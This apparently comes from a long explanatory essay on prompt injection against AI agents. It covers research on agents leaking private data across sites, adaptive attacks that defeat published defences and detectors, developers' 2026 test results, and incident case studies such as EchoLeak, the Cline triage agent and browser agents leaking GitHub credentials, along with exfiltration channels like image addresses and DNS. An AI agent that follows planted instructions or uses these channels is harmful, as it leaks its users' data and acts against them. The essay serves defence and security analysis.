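In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task on a page with private information, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then a second task on another site. The second site contained planted instructions to enter the private details there. A run counted as a violation only if the exact details appeared. The figures for ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, add up to 99 violations in 150 runs. On imitation Google Forms, where an attacker can control the whole form, the count was 29 out of 30.

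The researchers ran each combination of sites only three times on Atlas, so the rates for individual pairs mean little. They ran BrowserOS, an open-source browser agent, 100 times per combination. With GPT-5.4 as the model and hand-written attacks, its violation rates ranged from 3% to 42% on imitation Reddit pages and from 81% to 100% on the forms. When the agent visited the two sites in turn and the second contained no planted text, the researchers saw no violations. At least in that test, the agents leaked data because of the hostile text, not at random.

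Instructions, like data, can cross from one site to another. In Hossen's main experiment, a user asked a browser agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page claimed that an access review was blocking the work, linked to a separate site, and told the reader to use "the default positive option" there. The site had one button, which gave an outside program access to the user's account. In a companion test, agents registered an attacker's address to receive the account's billing events. Agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs and in none of the 92 runs with a harmless note.

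Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but the attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. These tests used a purpose-built server that required no password or confirmation at the moment of approval. A service that required either might have stopped some of the attacks, so the perfect score probably overstates the risk on stricter sites.

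Applying the same-origin policy to agents would block some legitimate tasks and allow some attacks. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a user who wants an agent to check a discount on one website against the regular price on another, which requires carrying information across origins. In another of the paper's cases, a malicious message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email into her public profile. The policy would allow this because both fields belong to the same origin. The policy works for scripts because a script from one site rarely needs another site's private data, whereas people often use agents to combine information from several places.

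### What the mail server can verify

The mail assistant never visits a second website, but the server that receives its forwarding request has the same difficulty. It can verify the following:

- It issued the token, the token has not expired, and nobody has revoked it.
- The token belongs to the manager's account, and the server issued it to the mail assistant.
- The token's scope includes sending mail.
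- The message is well formed and respects any limits the administrator has set, for example on attachments or the number of recipients.

It cannot verify these points:

- The manager asked for a message to go out.
- She chose the recipient, or has ever heard of the address.
- The assistant collected these particular emails for her purposes.
- Her request, rather than a line in an invoice, led the model to propose the call.

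Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices. A message in the inbox contains a payment request, the agent delegates the work to a second agent without passing on the read-only restriction, and the payment service receives a valid credential. With the mail assistant, the attack can succeed without a dropped restriction because the assistant's single token already permits sending.

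A stronger credential would not supply the missing facts. The firm could use a token that expires after five minutes or works only on one machine. Either measure would help against theft, but it would only make the server more certain that the assistant sent the request, which was already clear. Surapani and colleagues find a similar limit in the permission systems of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. These systems can restrict the categories of tools an agent may use, but the agent's credential does not record which user task justifies a particular call.

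The harness has more information, because it holds the manager's original request and everything the assistant has read since. It could compare the tool call with what she asked for, but it has no direct record of which sentence produced the call. Siu and colleagues observe that somebody has to infer that from the workings of the neural network.

### Capabilities when the model chooses among them

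Hardy's solution might seem to supply what the mail server lacks. Surapani and colleagues even argue that confused deputies cannot arise under a strict capability discipline, in which each component can use only the references it holds.

Suppose a designer rebuilds the mail assistant on that principle. The harness gives the model one capability for searching and reading the mailbox, one for replying to the manager, and one for sending a message to any address. Every tool call must specify the capability it uses, so no ambient authority remains. After the assistant reads the invoice, the model makes a valid call using the third capability and sends the messages outside the firm, as before.

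Hardy's compiler was safe with capabilities because a programmer had decided which capability each part of the code would use. A customer's input could not make the code that wrote debugging output use the capability for the statistics file. In the assistant, the model makes that decision again at every step, based on a context window that includes the stranger's text.

Capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack, even in ordinary programs, as Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They define a program as free of such attacks if, for every protected location, either the attacker cannot affect what the program writes there or the attacker could have written it directly. Capabilities prevent attacks that depend on handing the deputy a reference, as Tymshare's customer did with the name of the billing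 file, but not attacks in which the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences how the deputy uses it.

One of their examples is a program that copies a value from a place the attacker controls into a protected location. Another program writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker sets. The attacker supplies neither the reference to that location nor the number, but still determines which number is written. An agent that selects a tool because of a sentence in an invoice resembles the second program, but the agent has far more than two options.

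Rajani and colleagues also prove that capabilities prevent every such attack if the deputy never acquires a protected reference that the attacker wants to use. They concede that this restriction makes their language useless for almost all practical purposes. David C recommends a comparable rule for agents, taken from an online discussion between two developers, under which a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A supplier has no right to read the manager's mailbox, so an assistant that followed this rule in a single context window could open the first invoice but would then lose the access it needed to open the second.

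The 2016 paper's alternative is to track where values come from. The full version labels every value with the sources that influenced it, including influence through a choice such as the one between 41 and 42, and prevents untrusted sources from affecting protected locations. This stops all the attacks in the paper's small language, but it also blocks legitimate influence. Submitting a longer program to a pay-per-use compiler ought to change the customer's bill, so Rajani and colleagues let the programmer exempt parts of the code from the rule. An agent would need such exemptions almost everywhere, because the supplier's invoice is supposed to determine the due date in the assistant's reply, and once the model has read the invoice, anything it produces may depend on it.

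Capabilities still help if something other than the model chooses them before any outside text arrives. If the manager asks for a list of due dates, the harness could grant only searching, reading and replying to the manager, so the assistant could not forward anything. The choice is harder when the task involves writing to outsiders. If the manager asks the assistant to answer every supplier who has asked about a late payment, the harness cannot name the recipients in advance, because the assistant has to find them in the mail.

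## Why a low rate of successful attacks is still a vulnerability

When the harness cannot restrict recipients in advance, the firm depends on the model to ignore instructions like the one in the doctored invoice. Current models ignore most of them. The mail assistant might, for example, ignore 99 out of 100.

SQL injection fails against a parameterised query however many times the attacker tries. The assistant blocks 99% of attacks, which still gives the attacker a chance with every message, and the attacker decides how many messages to send.

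### How small chances add up

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker who sends the manager a hundred different messages will probably succeed with at least one, and 69 messages are enough for a 50% chance. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers the chance of success with a hundred messages to about 10%, but an attacker who sends a thousand still has about a 63% chance.

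An attack success rate of one per cent is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate for an adaptive attacker in tests by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and calls it a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

Some attackers do not care whose account they reach. If one of them sends a message to a million users, and each user's assistant follows it with probability 0.1%, the expected number of successes is 1,000. The attacker may not need a mailing list. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July 2026, Anthropic warns that one text on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it.

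A small chance of success per attack is acceptable if an attacker cannot make enough attempts for it to matter. A 128-bit encryption key has 2^128 possible values, so someone who made a billion guesses a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of finding it. A four-digit PIN is far easier to guess, but a bank card that locks after three wrong guesses limits a thief to 3 chances in 10,000. With the mail assistant, a patient attacker can make enough attempts to have a realistic chance of success, and shutting the assistant off after three suspicious messages would cut the manager off from her mail.

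### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Neither assumption holds in practice, so the formula's result can be too high or too low.

The formula gives too high a figure when some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of attempts. If every attempt had carried that same chance, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where its success rate was therefore about 7.5%.

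Older figures show the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. This clustering only partly helps a defender, because an attacker who finds the weak task can keep returning to it.

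The formula gives too low a figure when the attacker learns. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, trained an automated attacker against a detector called Data Sentinel. Its early attempts all failed. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, then quickly refined them into one that defeated the detector. Applying the formula with a value of p estimated from the early rounds would have made the detector look almost unbreakable.

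If attacks succeed 0.1% of the time on average and an attacker sends one message to a million users, the expected number of successes is 1,000 whether or not the assistants fail independently. Independence affects only how much the actual number varies. If the assistants respond independently, it will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100. If they all run the same model and respond identically, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody is affected and a 0.1% chance that everybody is. But an attacker can improve those odds by subscribing to the same product, testing messages on his own account and sending only one that worked. The 0.1% average then no longer applies to the message that users receive.

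### Defences under adaptive attack

Data Sentinel was one of 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out to break. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or against a general-purpose automated attack that nobody had adjusted to the defence. The 12 fall into four groups:

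- Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. They include spotlighting, a method that repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO, which uses an optimised defensive prompt.
- Trained defences, namely StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers, teach the model to resist examples of attacks.
- Detectors from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and Google (Model Armor), along with the research system PIGuard, try to recognise an attack and block it.
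- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check whose details the attacker supposedly does not know.

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly guard against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden help from a model. The other ten address prompt injection.

The researchers let their attackers query the defended system repeatedly and use its responses to revise the next attempt. Against detectors, the automated attacker also received the detector's confidence score. The researchers used two kinds of automated attacker that worked from text alone and one that used the model's internal calculations. They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

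Their most detailed comparison used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The fixed attack was a standard AgentDojo template. The adaptive attacker could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with each defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Tasks completed |
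|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

A tester who used only the fixed attack would have seen no successful attacks on GPT-5 Mini in any of the eight configurations, including the one with no defence, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in at least 47% of scenarios in each.

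The remaining defences did no better. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers redirected the model to a task of their own, which it performed with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. On Meta's Llama 3.3 model, the automated attacker beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time once it had MELON's paper and code.

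People were better attackers than the automated search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, the best single participant in 75%, and the participants collectively in all 29. In one challenge, where GPT-5 Mini ran with the repeated-request defence, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded, but so many people submitted attacks that this was enough to break the defence.

A higher per-submission success rate also doesn't reliably indicate a weaker model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9.3% of submissions without the PromptGuard detector and 23.8% with it. The detector probably didn't make the model weaker. The contest rewarded shorter versions of successful attacks, so participants had a reason to keep resubmitting attacks that already worked.

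None of these percentages estimates how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because an attacker who emails a malicious invoice does not normally get 800 tries with feedback on each. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. They also left out designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack could not have succeeded against such designs in most of their scenarios.

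### Filters and injection detectors

A detector usually works separately from the agent's main model. It checks incoming material before the agent reads it, or checks the agent's output, and returns a score for how likely an attack is. The harness blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Three of the four detectors in the study are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth is Google's Model Armor, and Google has not published how it works.

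Choosing a detector's threshold is hard because attacks are rare. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will then block about 100 harmless documents for every attack that arrives. A firm that finds this intolerable will raise the threshold, and more attacks will get through. The table shows how much a strict setting can interfere with ordinary work. PIGuard allowed the fewest adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the remaining protection would last if the detectors were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

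Data Sentinel and MELON detect attacks by what a text does to a model instead of what it looks like. Data Sentinel gives a separate model the suspect text and asks it to repeat a secret word while ignoring that text. If the word is missing from the reply, the text has presumably taken over the model. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the outside text probably caused it. Both tests miss an attack that doesn't take effect during the test.

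Developers commonly report a detector's average performance over a list of attacks. Let m(x) be the probability that the detector misses a text x. A test on N known attacks measures the average,

$$\bar{m} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(x_i)$$

whereas an attacker looks for a text that makes m(x) as large as possible. If a detector catches 990 attacks from a list of 1,000, the average miss rate is 1%. But if the ten it missed get past it every time, an attacker who finds one of them faces a miss rate of 100%, and can use the same text against every customer of that detector.

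The average is a poor measure for the mail assistant, because forwarding a single batch of bank correspondence does the damage, however many earlier attempts the detector blocked. It is reasonable for a junk advertising filter, since each advert that slips through takes a few seconds of the reader's time and removing 99% of them removes most of the nuisance. A detector that sees only the text also cannot catch some attacks, such as the emails with false claims of authority.

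A second detector helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. Two detectors that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss 0.25% if their misses are independent, but still 5% if they miss the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues got attacks past several detectors combined. They nevertheless recommend detectors as one layer of a larger defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

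### Results that developers published in 2026

Developers now publish more demanding tests than those Nasr and colleagues criticised. The table shows Anthropic's results for Opus 5 and those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Anthropic ran the Opus 5 tests, and those in the first three rows used attacks or software from Gray Swan. Gray Swan ran the outside test of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI ran the internal one. The Opus 5 figures are for the model in extended-thinking mode, without additional safeguards.

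| Model and setting | Attempts | Attacks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5: coding, computer use and other tools | 15 | Fixed set of 1,130 | 2.0% (0.2% with one attempt) |
| Opus 5: coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Adaptive, tuned on earlier models | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios |
| Opus 5: computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Adaptive | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Opus 5: web browser | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | By professional testers | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
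| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards: coding, computer use and other tools | 15 per scenario | Fixed set of 1,810 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra: internal test | Average per query | By OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.21% |

Attack success rates have fallen wherever a developer ran the same test on an older model. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, in 7.03% of the coding attempts and 31.5% of the browser attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which preceded Astra, had attack success rates of 27.0% on Gray Swan's test and 3.77% on OpenAI's internal test. The improvements are large, but newer models are not uniformly better. Attacks succeeded in 29.7% of the browser attempts against Mythos 5, another recent Claude model, and in 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5.

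Anthropic's added safeguards reduced the rates further. Its products use probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. With the probes on, attackers succeeded in four of the 40 coding scenarios instead of 13. Some products also offer an "auto mode", which adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In the browser test, no attack on Opus 5 got past auto mode, and only one of 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 did. The Opus 4.8 result is arguably more informative, because hundreds of attacks on that model had succeeded without the added safeguards.

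Zero failures in 129 scenarios is too little evidence for the headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what users will encounter, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers also do not choose their attacks at random, and Anthropic does not report whether the testers had revised theirs specifically against auto mode.

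VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment in February 2026. On the newer coding test, however, attackers succeeded at least once against the later Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios. It is more likely that the test became harder than that the model became worse. Opus 4.6 was also much weaker when it operated a screen, where attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

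Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. The success rate of attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol is 20.0% at 15 attempts in Anthropic's table and 27.0% in OpenAI's, although both used attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. OpenAI's set included attacks from a later round. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra therefore do not show that Opus 5 is four times as secure as Astra.

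Each company's own results also have gaps. Shade's developers had tuned it for the coding test on earlier models, so part of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may come from the attack being better suited to the older model. OpenAI trained Astra against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used GPT-Red's evaluations for the internal test, so the 0.21% may partly reflect Astra's resistance to an attacker it was trained against.

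Some developers have published much less. VentureBeat compared safety documents for models released by spring 2026 and found that Google's document for Gemini 3 gave no prompt injection results, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave only one score, measured against known attacks.

### When a low rate is good enough

Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), calls Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and finds this more exciting than its other test scores. Someone who agrees can fairly object that no security measure is perfect and that defenders mostly just make attacks harder.

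The economics support part of this. An attacker who gains g from a success and pays c for each attempt makes a profit on average only if

$$p\,g > c$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, so reducing p from 1% to 0.01% raises the expected number from 100 to 10,000. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Detection raises c, because a developer who sees a new attack can train the next model to resist it.

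But c can be very small. If a message costs a tenth of a cent to send and a success is worth $500, the attack remains profitable until p drops below one in 500,000. The defences in the adaptive study did not raise the number of attempts needed by much. In the scenarios where the attacker eventually succeeded, it typically needed 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. Against GPT-5 Mini, it needed 58 with no defence and 110 with MELON. The roughly 12-fold drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on the coding test is a bigger obstacle.

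Whether a low success rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose a firm's assistant reads 1,000 hostile messages a year and follows one in a thousand, so the firm should expect about one successful attack a year. If the assistant can only sort mail into folders, a manager loses a few minutes looking for a misplaced invoice, which is a poor reason to give up a useful tool. If the assistant can pay invoices, one successful attack a year might cost more than the assistant saves. Even then, a robust model helps because it can reduce the burden on the other defences, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges.

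### Agents and phished employees

Firms also give credentials to people who read hostile mail and make mistakes. In phishing, an attacker sends a deceptive message to get an employee to reveal a password, open a malicious file or make a payment. There are always some employees who fall for it, yet firms still give employees credentials. If an assistant makes fewer mistakes than the office manager, it seems odd to call only the assistant a vulnerability.

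An employee who can be deceived is also a vulnerability, so firms require a second signature on large payments, limit which records she can open, and ask staff to phone any supplier that announces a new bank account. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI compares an agent to a support employee who can issue refunds, but only up to a cap that separate software enforces. The fact that people can be deceived too is a good reason not to demand a perfect model before using one. It does not justify giving an agent more unsupervised authority than a firm would give an employee who could be deceived as often.

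It is hard to say whether employees or AI agents are deceived more often, because phishing exercises usually count how many employees click on a link, while injection tests count the harmful actions an agent completes. The deceptions are also hard to compare, because a message that would never fool a person may steer a model, and vice versa. Even if the error rates were equal, the errors would differ in how they spread and who is responsible for them.

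An agent can search a mailbox, collect the bank correspondence and send it out within seconds of reading the invoice. An employee given the same request takes longer, and in that time she may have doubts, ask a colleague or see a warning from the bank. Speed can also help the defender, since an administrator can suspend every agent in the firm at once, but somebody has to notice the attack first.

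An agent also reads far more than an employee does. If it opens every message, attachment and linked page, it encounters hostile text that a busy employee would have deleted unread, so it makes more errors even at the same error rate per message.

Employees differ, so if an attacker sends the same deceptive message to 500 of them, some may comply, but another may report it and the firm can warn everyone. Five hundred agents running the same model share the same weakness, and none will report the attack unless the developer has built in a way to do so. An attacker can also rehearse privately against a copy of the model, which he cannot do with an employee. Switching models may not stop an attack, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. Anthropic chose the 1,130 attacks in its benchmark for that property. Uniformity does make repairs easier, because training a model to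 resist a new attack improves every copy, whereas a firm has to train each employee and each replacement.

An agent tricked into sending money to a fraudster starts its next session with the same weakness unless someone saves the lesson or updates the model. An employee who fell for the same trick would probably recognise it next time. She could also explain what she saw and why she believed it, and she has a job and a reputation to lose. The agent has no such stake, and its account of why it acted is more text from the same model. Responsibility therefore has to fall on some combination of the user who gave it the task, the firm that granted the credential and the company that built the model.

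Controls designed for people may therefore need adjusting for agents. A daily report of unusual payments may be enough when an employee can make only a few payments an hour. An agent could make hundreds before anyone opens the report, each below the amount that requires a second signature.

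## How attacks on agents have led to data theft and damage

The documented attacks on agents have mostly involved private files and credentials, and researchers ran most of them to show that they worked. An exception was the attack on Cline, a coding tool, in February 2026, when somebody used a stolen credential to publish software under Cline's name. An agent that makes hundreds of fraudulent payments overnight is still hypothetical.

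### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It searches the employee's mailbox, files and chat history, and the company's internal websites, then puts the passages that seem relevant into the model's context window. Outsiders cannot use it, but in January 2025 researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could extract internal data through it by sending an employee a single email. Ravia (2025) describes the method in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

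The hostile text arrived in an ordinary email. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Copilot's search also had to find the email, so the researchers made it long, with sections on common office topics such as leave and staff induction. Many different questions would then match some part of it.

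The attack used the employee's permission to read company data. Copilot could not send mail, so the researchers had it include an image in its answer and put the most sensitive material from the context window into the image's web address. A browser fetches the image as soon as it displays the answer, which sends the address and the data in it to the server hosting the image.

To prevent this, Microsoft had Copilot remove external links and images from its answers, but the filter missed an alternative way of writing them. The page's content security policy also restricted the browser to loading images from listed domains. The attacker's server was not listed, but Microsoft Teams was, and one of its services would fetch any address passed to it. The browser therefore contacted Teams, which contacted the attacker's server. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot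 did not list it as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found related problems in May and finished about five months after the first report, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the link and image formats in question from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. These options offer stronger protection but make Copilot less useful for questions about external messages.

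News reports called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click anything, though she did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing data theft in a production system. Although the product was in everyday use, the theft was a demonstration, and Microsoft stated that the flaw had affected no customers. Willison (2025), in *11th June 2025*, describes the method as an extended version of leaks already seen in a dozen products.

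### The Cline issue-triage agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers manage the project on GitHub. In December 2025 they added an automated job that ran Anthropic's Claude to analyse and reply to each new issue, which is GitHub's term for a bug report or request. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system.

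The job copied the issue's title directly into the prompt, so an attacker could put hostile text there. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes testing this on a copy of the project, where Claude ran his commands in every attempt.

The agent could read the code and write on issues but not change the code, and its temporary machine disappeared after each run. However, GitHub gives each project a cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time. The triage job could write to the same cache from which Cline's nightly release job loaded software components. An attacker who controlled the agent could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine components, then leave altered ones under the same names. That night the release job, which had never read the issue, would run the attacker's code while holding the credentials for publishing Cline.

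Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January. He followed up several times without getting a substantive answer and published his findings on 9 February. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) acknowledges that the developers acted only after Khan published. They removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing the credentials, but they deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent.

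The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines may be lower because one machine can download a package more than once. Rizwan reports that the attacker took no user data and that OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But OpenClaw is an agent that can have full access to a computer, and the people who received it had not asked for it.

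Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the token, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, so prompt injection is less certain than LWN's headline suggests. The circumstantial evidence for prompt injection is still fairly strong. According to a timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an account whose name resembled GitHub's own opened and closed test issues on 31 January. Over the next few days, the nightly release job failed in ways that Khan recognised as signs of his own publicly available cache-tampering tool. On 10 February, an anonymous sender told him they had working Cline credentials. Khan considers the triage agent the most obvious way in, but does not claim to have proved it.

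Rizwan compares the original design of Cline's automated jobs to "giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline's developers removed the AI triage jobs and stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. They also replaced the long-lived npm token with a system that ties each release to a specific automated job.

### A Jira ticket read by a coding agent

A connector gives an agent access to an outside service, such as a database or a work-tracking system. In August 2025, Marina Simakov of the security firm Zenity published an attack that used a connector between Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Jira, where teams record tasks as tickets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the attack among its case studies.

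When the agent Cursor read a ticket that looked harmless but contained hostile text, it leaked secrets from the code repository and personal files from the developer's computer, such as credentials for Amazon's cloud service. Small changes in the wording were enough to get past the model's safeguards. The agent could access files unrelated to the ticket because it had the permissions of the developer's own operating-system account.

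The attack worked only if the developer had switched off confirmation for actions involving Jira, or had turned on a mode in which Cursor runs most actions without asking. People choose such settings because frequent confirmations slow their work, so the attack is plausible even though it doesn't affect every user. The paper describes no change by the company that makes Cursor. It recommends restricting the agent to the repositories or directories it is working on, but warns that a task may need files outside them.

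Coding agents also read text from strangers outside Jira, so disconnecting Jira would not have removed all of the risk. NVIDIA demonstrated an attack on Cursor through issues and pull requests (code changes that outsiders can propose to a public project). The agent had instructions to prefer pull requests as a source of information about the code.

### Browser agents and a logged-in GitHub account

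In June 2026 the security firm LayerX reported that a web page had led six browser agents to hand over credentials from a user's GitHub account. The agents included OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the demonstration.

In LayerX's test, the hostile text was on a page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. After solving it, the agent followed the page's instructions to open another address and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirected to the user's work repository on GitHub, where the user was already logged in. The agent used the user's session to read a file that the attacker could not see, then sent the attacker its contents. The file was harmless text that LayerX had put there in place of real credentials.

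LayerX is the only source for how the vendors responded. It says OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Anthropic attempted a fix that failed. It also says the makers of the other three agents, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, did not respond.

LayerX believes the puzzle worked by convincing the agents that they were in a game where ordinary rules did not apply. That is plausible, but Mascellino's report describes no trial of the same instructions without the puzzle, so it is unclear how much the game contributed. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on all six agents, but not how often it succeeds.

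A case from July 2026 looks similar but has a different cause. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude's extension started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked but did not check that the click was genuine, so the other extension could forge one. An attacker who can only place text on a page could not do this, because the user must first install the attacker's software. A conventional check on the click would prevent the attack.

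### Exits that look harmless

Fetching an image sends data as well as receiving it, because the request contains the full address, and an address of 2,000 characters has room for a password, an API key or a page of an email. This rarely matters on a conventional web page, because the page's author wrote the address and the program doesn't copy private text into it. A model, however, can read private text and then write an address that includes it. Some mail programs already block remote images because fetching one reveals to the sender that the recipient has opened the message, and with an agent the fetch can also send out the message's contents.

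Link previews create the same problem on a server. When someone posts a link in a chat program, the program often fetches the page to show its title and picture, so the data leaves even if nobody clicks the link. The Teams service in EchoLeak was part of such a preview system. It also shows a weakness in lists of approved destinations, since an approved service can forward requests to places not on the list. Willison adds in *The Summer of Johann* that approving a whole domain, such as a cloud provider's, may let an attacker receive data by renting a server inside it.

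An agent can leak data through a comment in a shared place without contacting an unfamiliar destination. The Cline agent had permission to write on issues because its job was to reply to them. If such an agent also had access to private material, it could put that material into a public reply, where the attacker could read it. The request would go to GitHub with a valid credential, for an operation the agent performs every day, so a filter that checks only the destination would let it through.

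Even looking up a website's name can leak data. Computers use the Domain Name System (DNS) to translate names into numerical addresses, and a lookup for a name in an attacker's domain normally reaches a server that the attacker controls. If the name contains encoded private text, the lookup sends that text out before the computer connects to any website, so a firewall that blocks the connection but allows the lookup doesn't prevent the leak. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this kind of leak in 2025 against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

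*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which Rehberger co-wrote, describes other ways he found to extract data through agents. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, copied personal details from a site where the user was logged in and pasted them into a text box on the attacker's page. The page captured them immediately, so a confirmation step before submitting the form would not have prevented the theft. Devin, a coding agent, had a tool that made programs on its machine reachable from the internet for testing. An attacker's web page got Devin to start a server that exposed its entire file system, make the server public with this tool and send the attacker the address. The attacker could then download the files from that address.

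A program that displays the model's output can also act on it. In a demonstration against the AI service DeepSeek, the assistant decoded a script hidden in a text file. The victim's browser then ran the script, which sent the attacker the token that kept the victim logged in. In another attack, a command-line tool printed control sequences, which a terminal obeys instead of displaying. They could alter the clipboard or send data through DNS. Web developers have long known to neutralise text from strangers before displaying it, but they have less reason to suspect text from their own assistant, even though a stranger may have determined what it contains.

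### Persistence and spread

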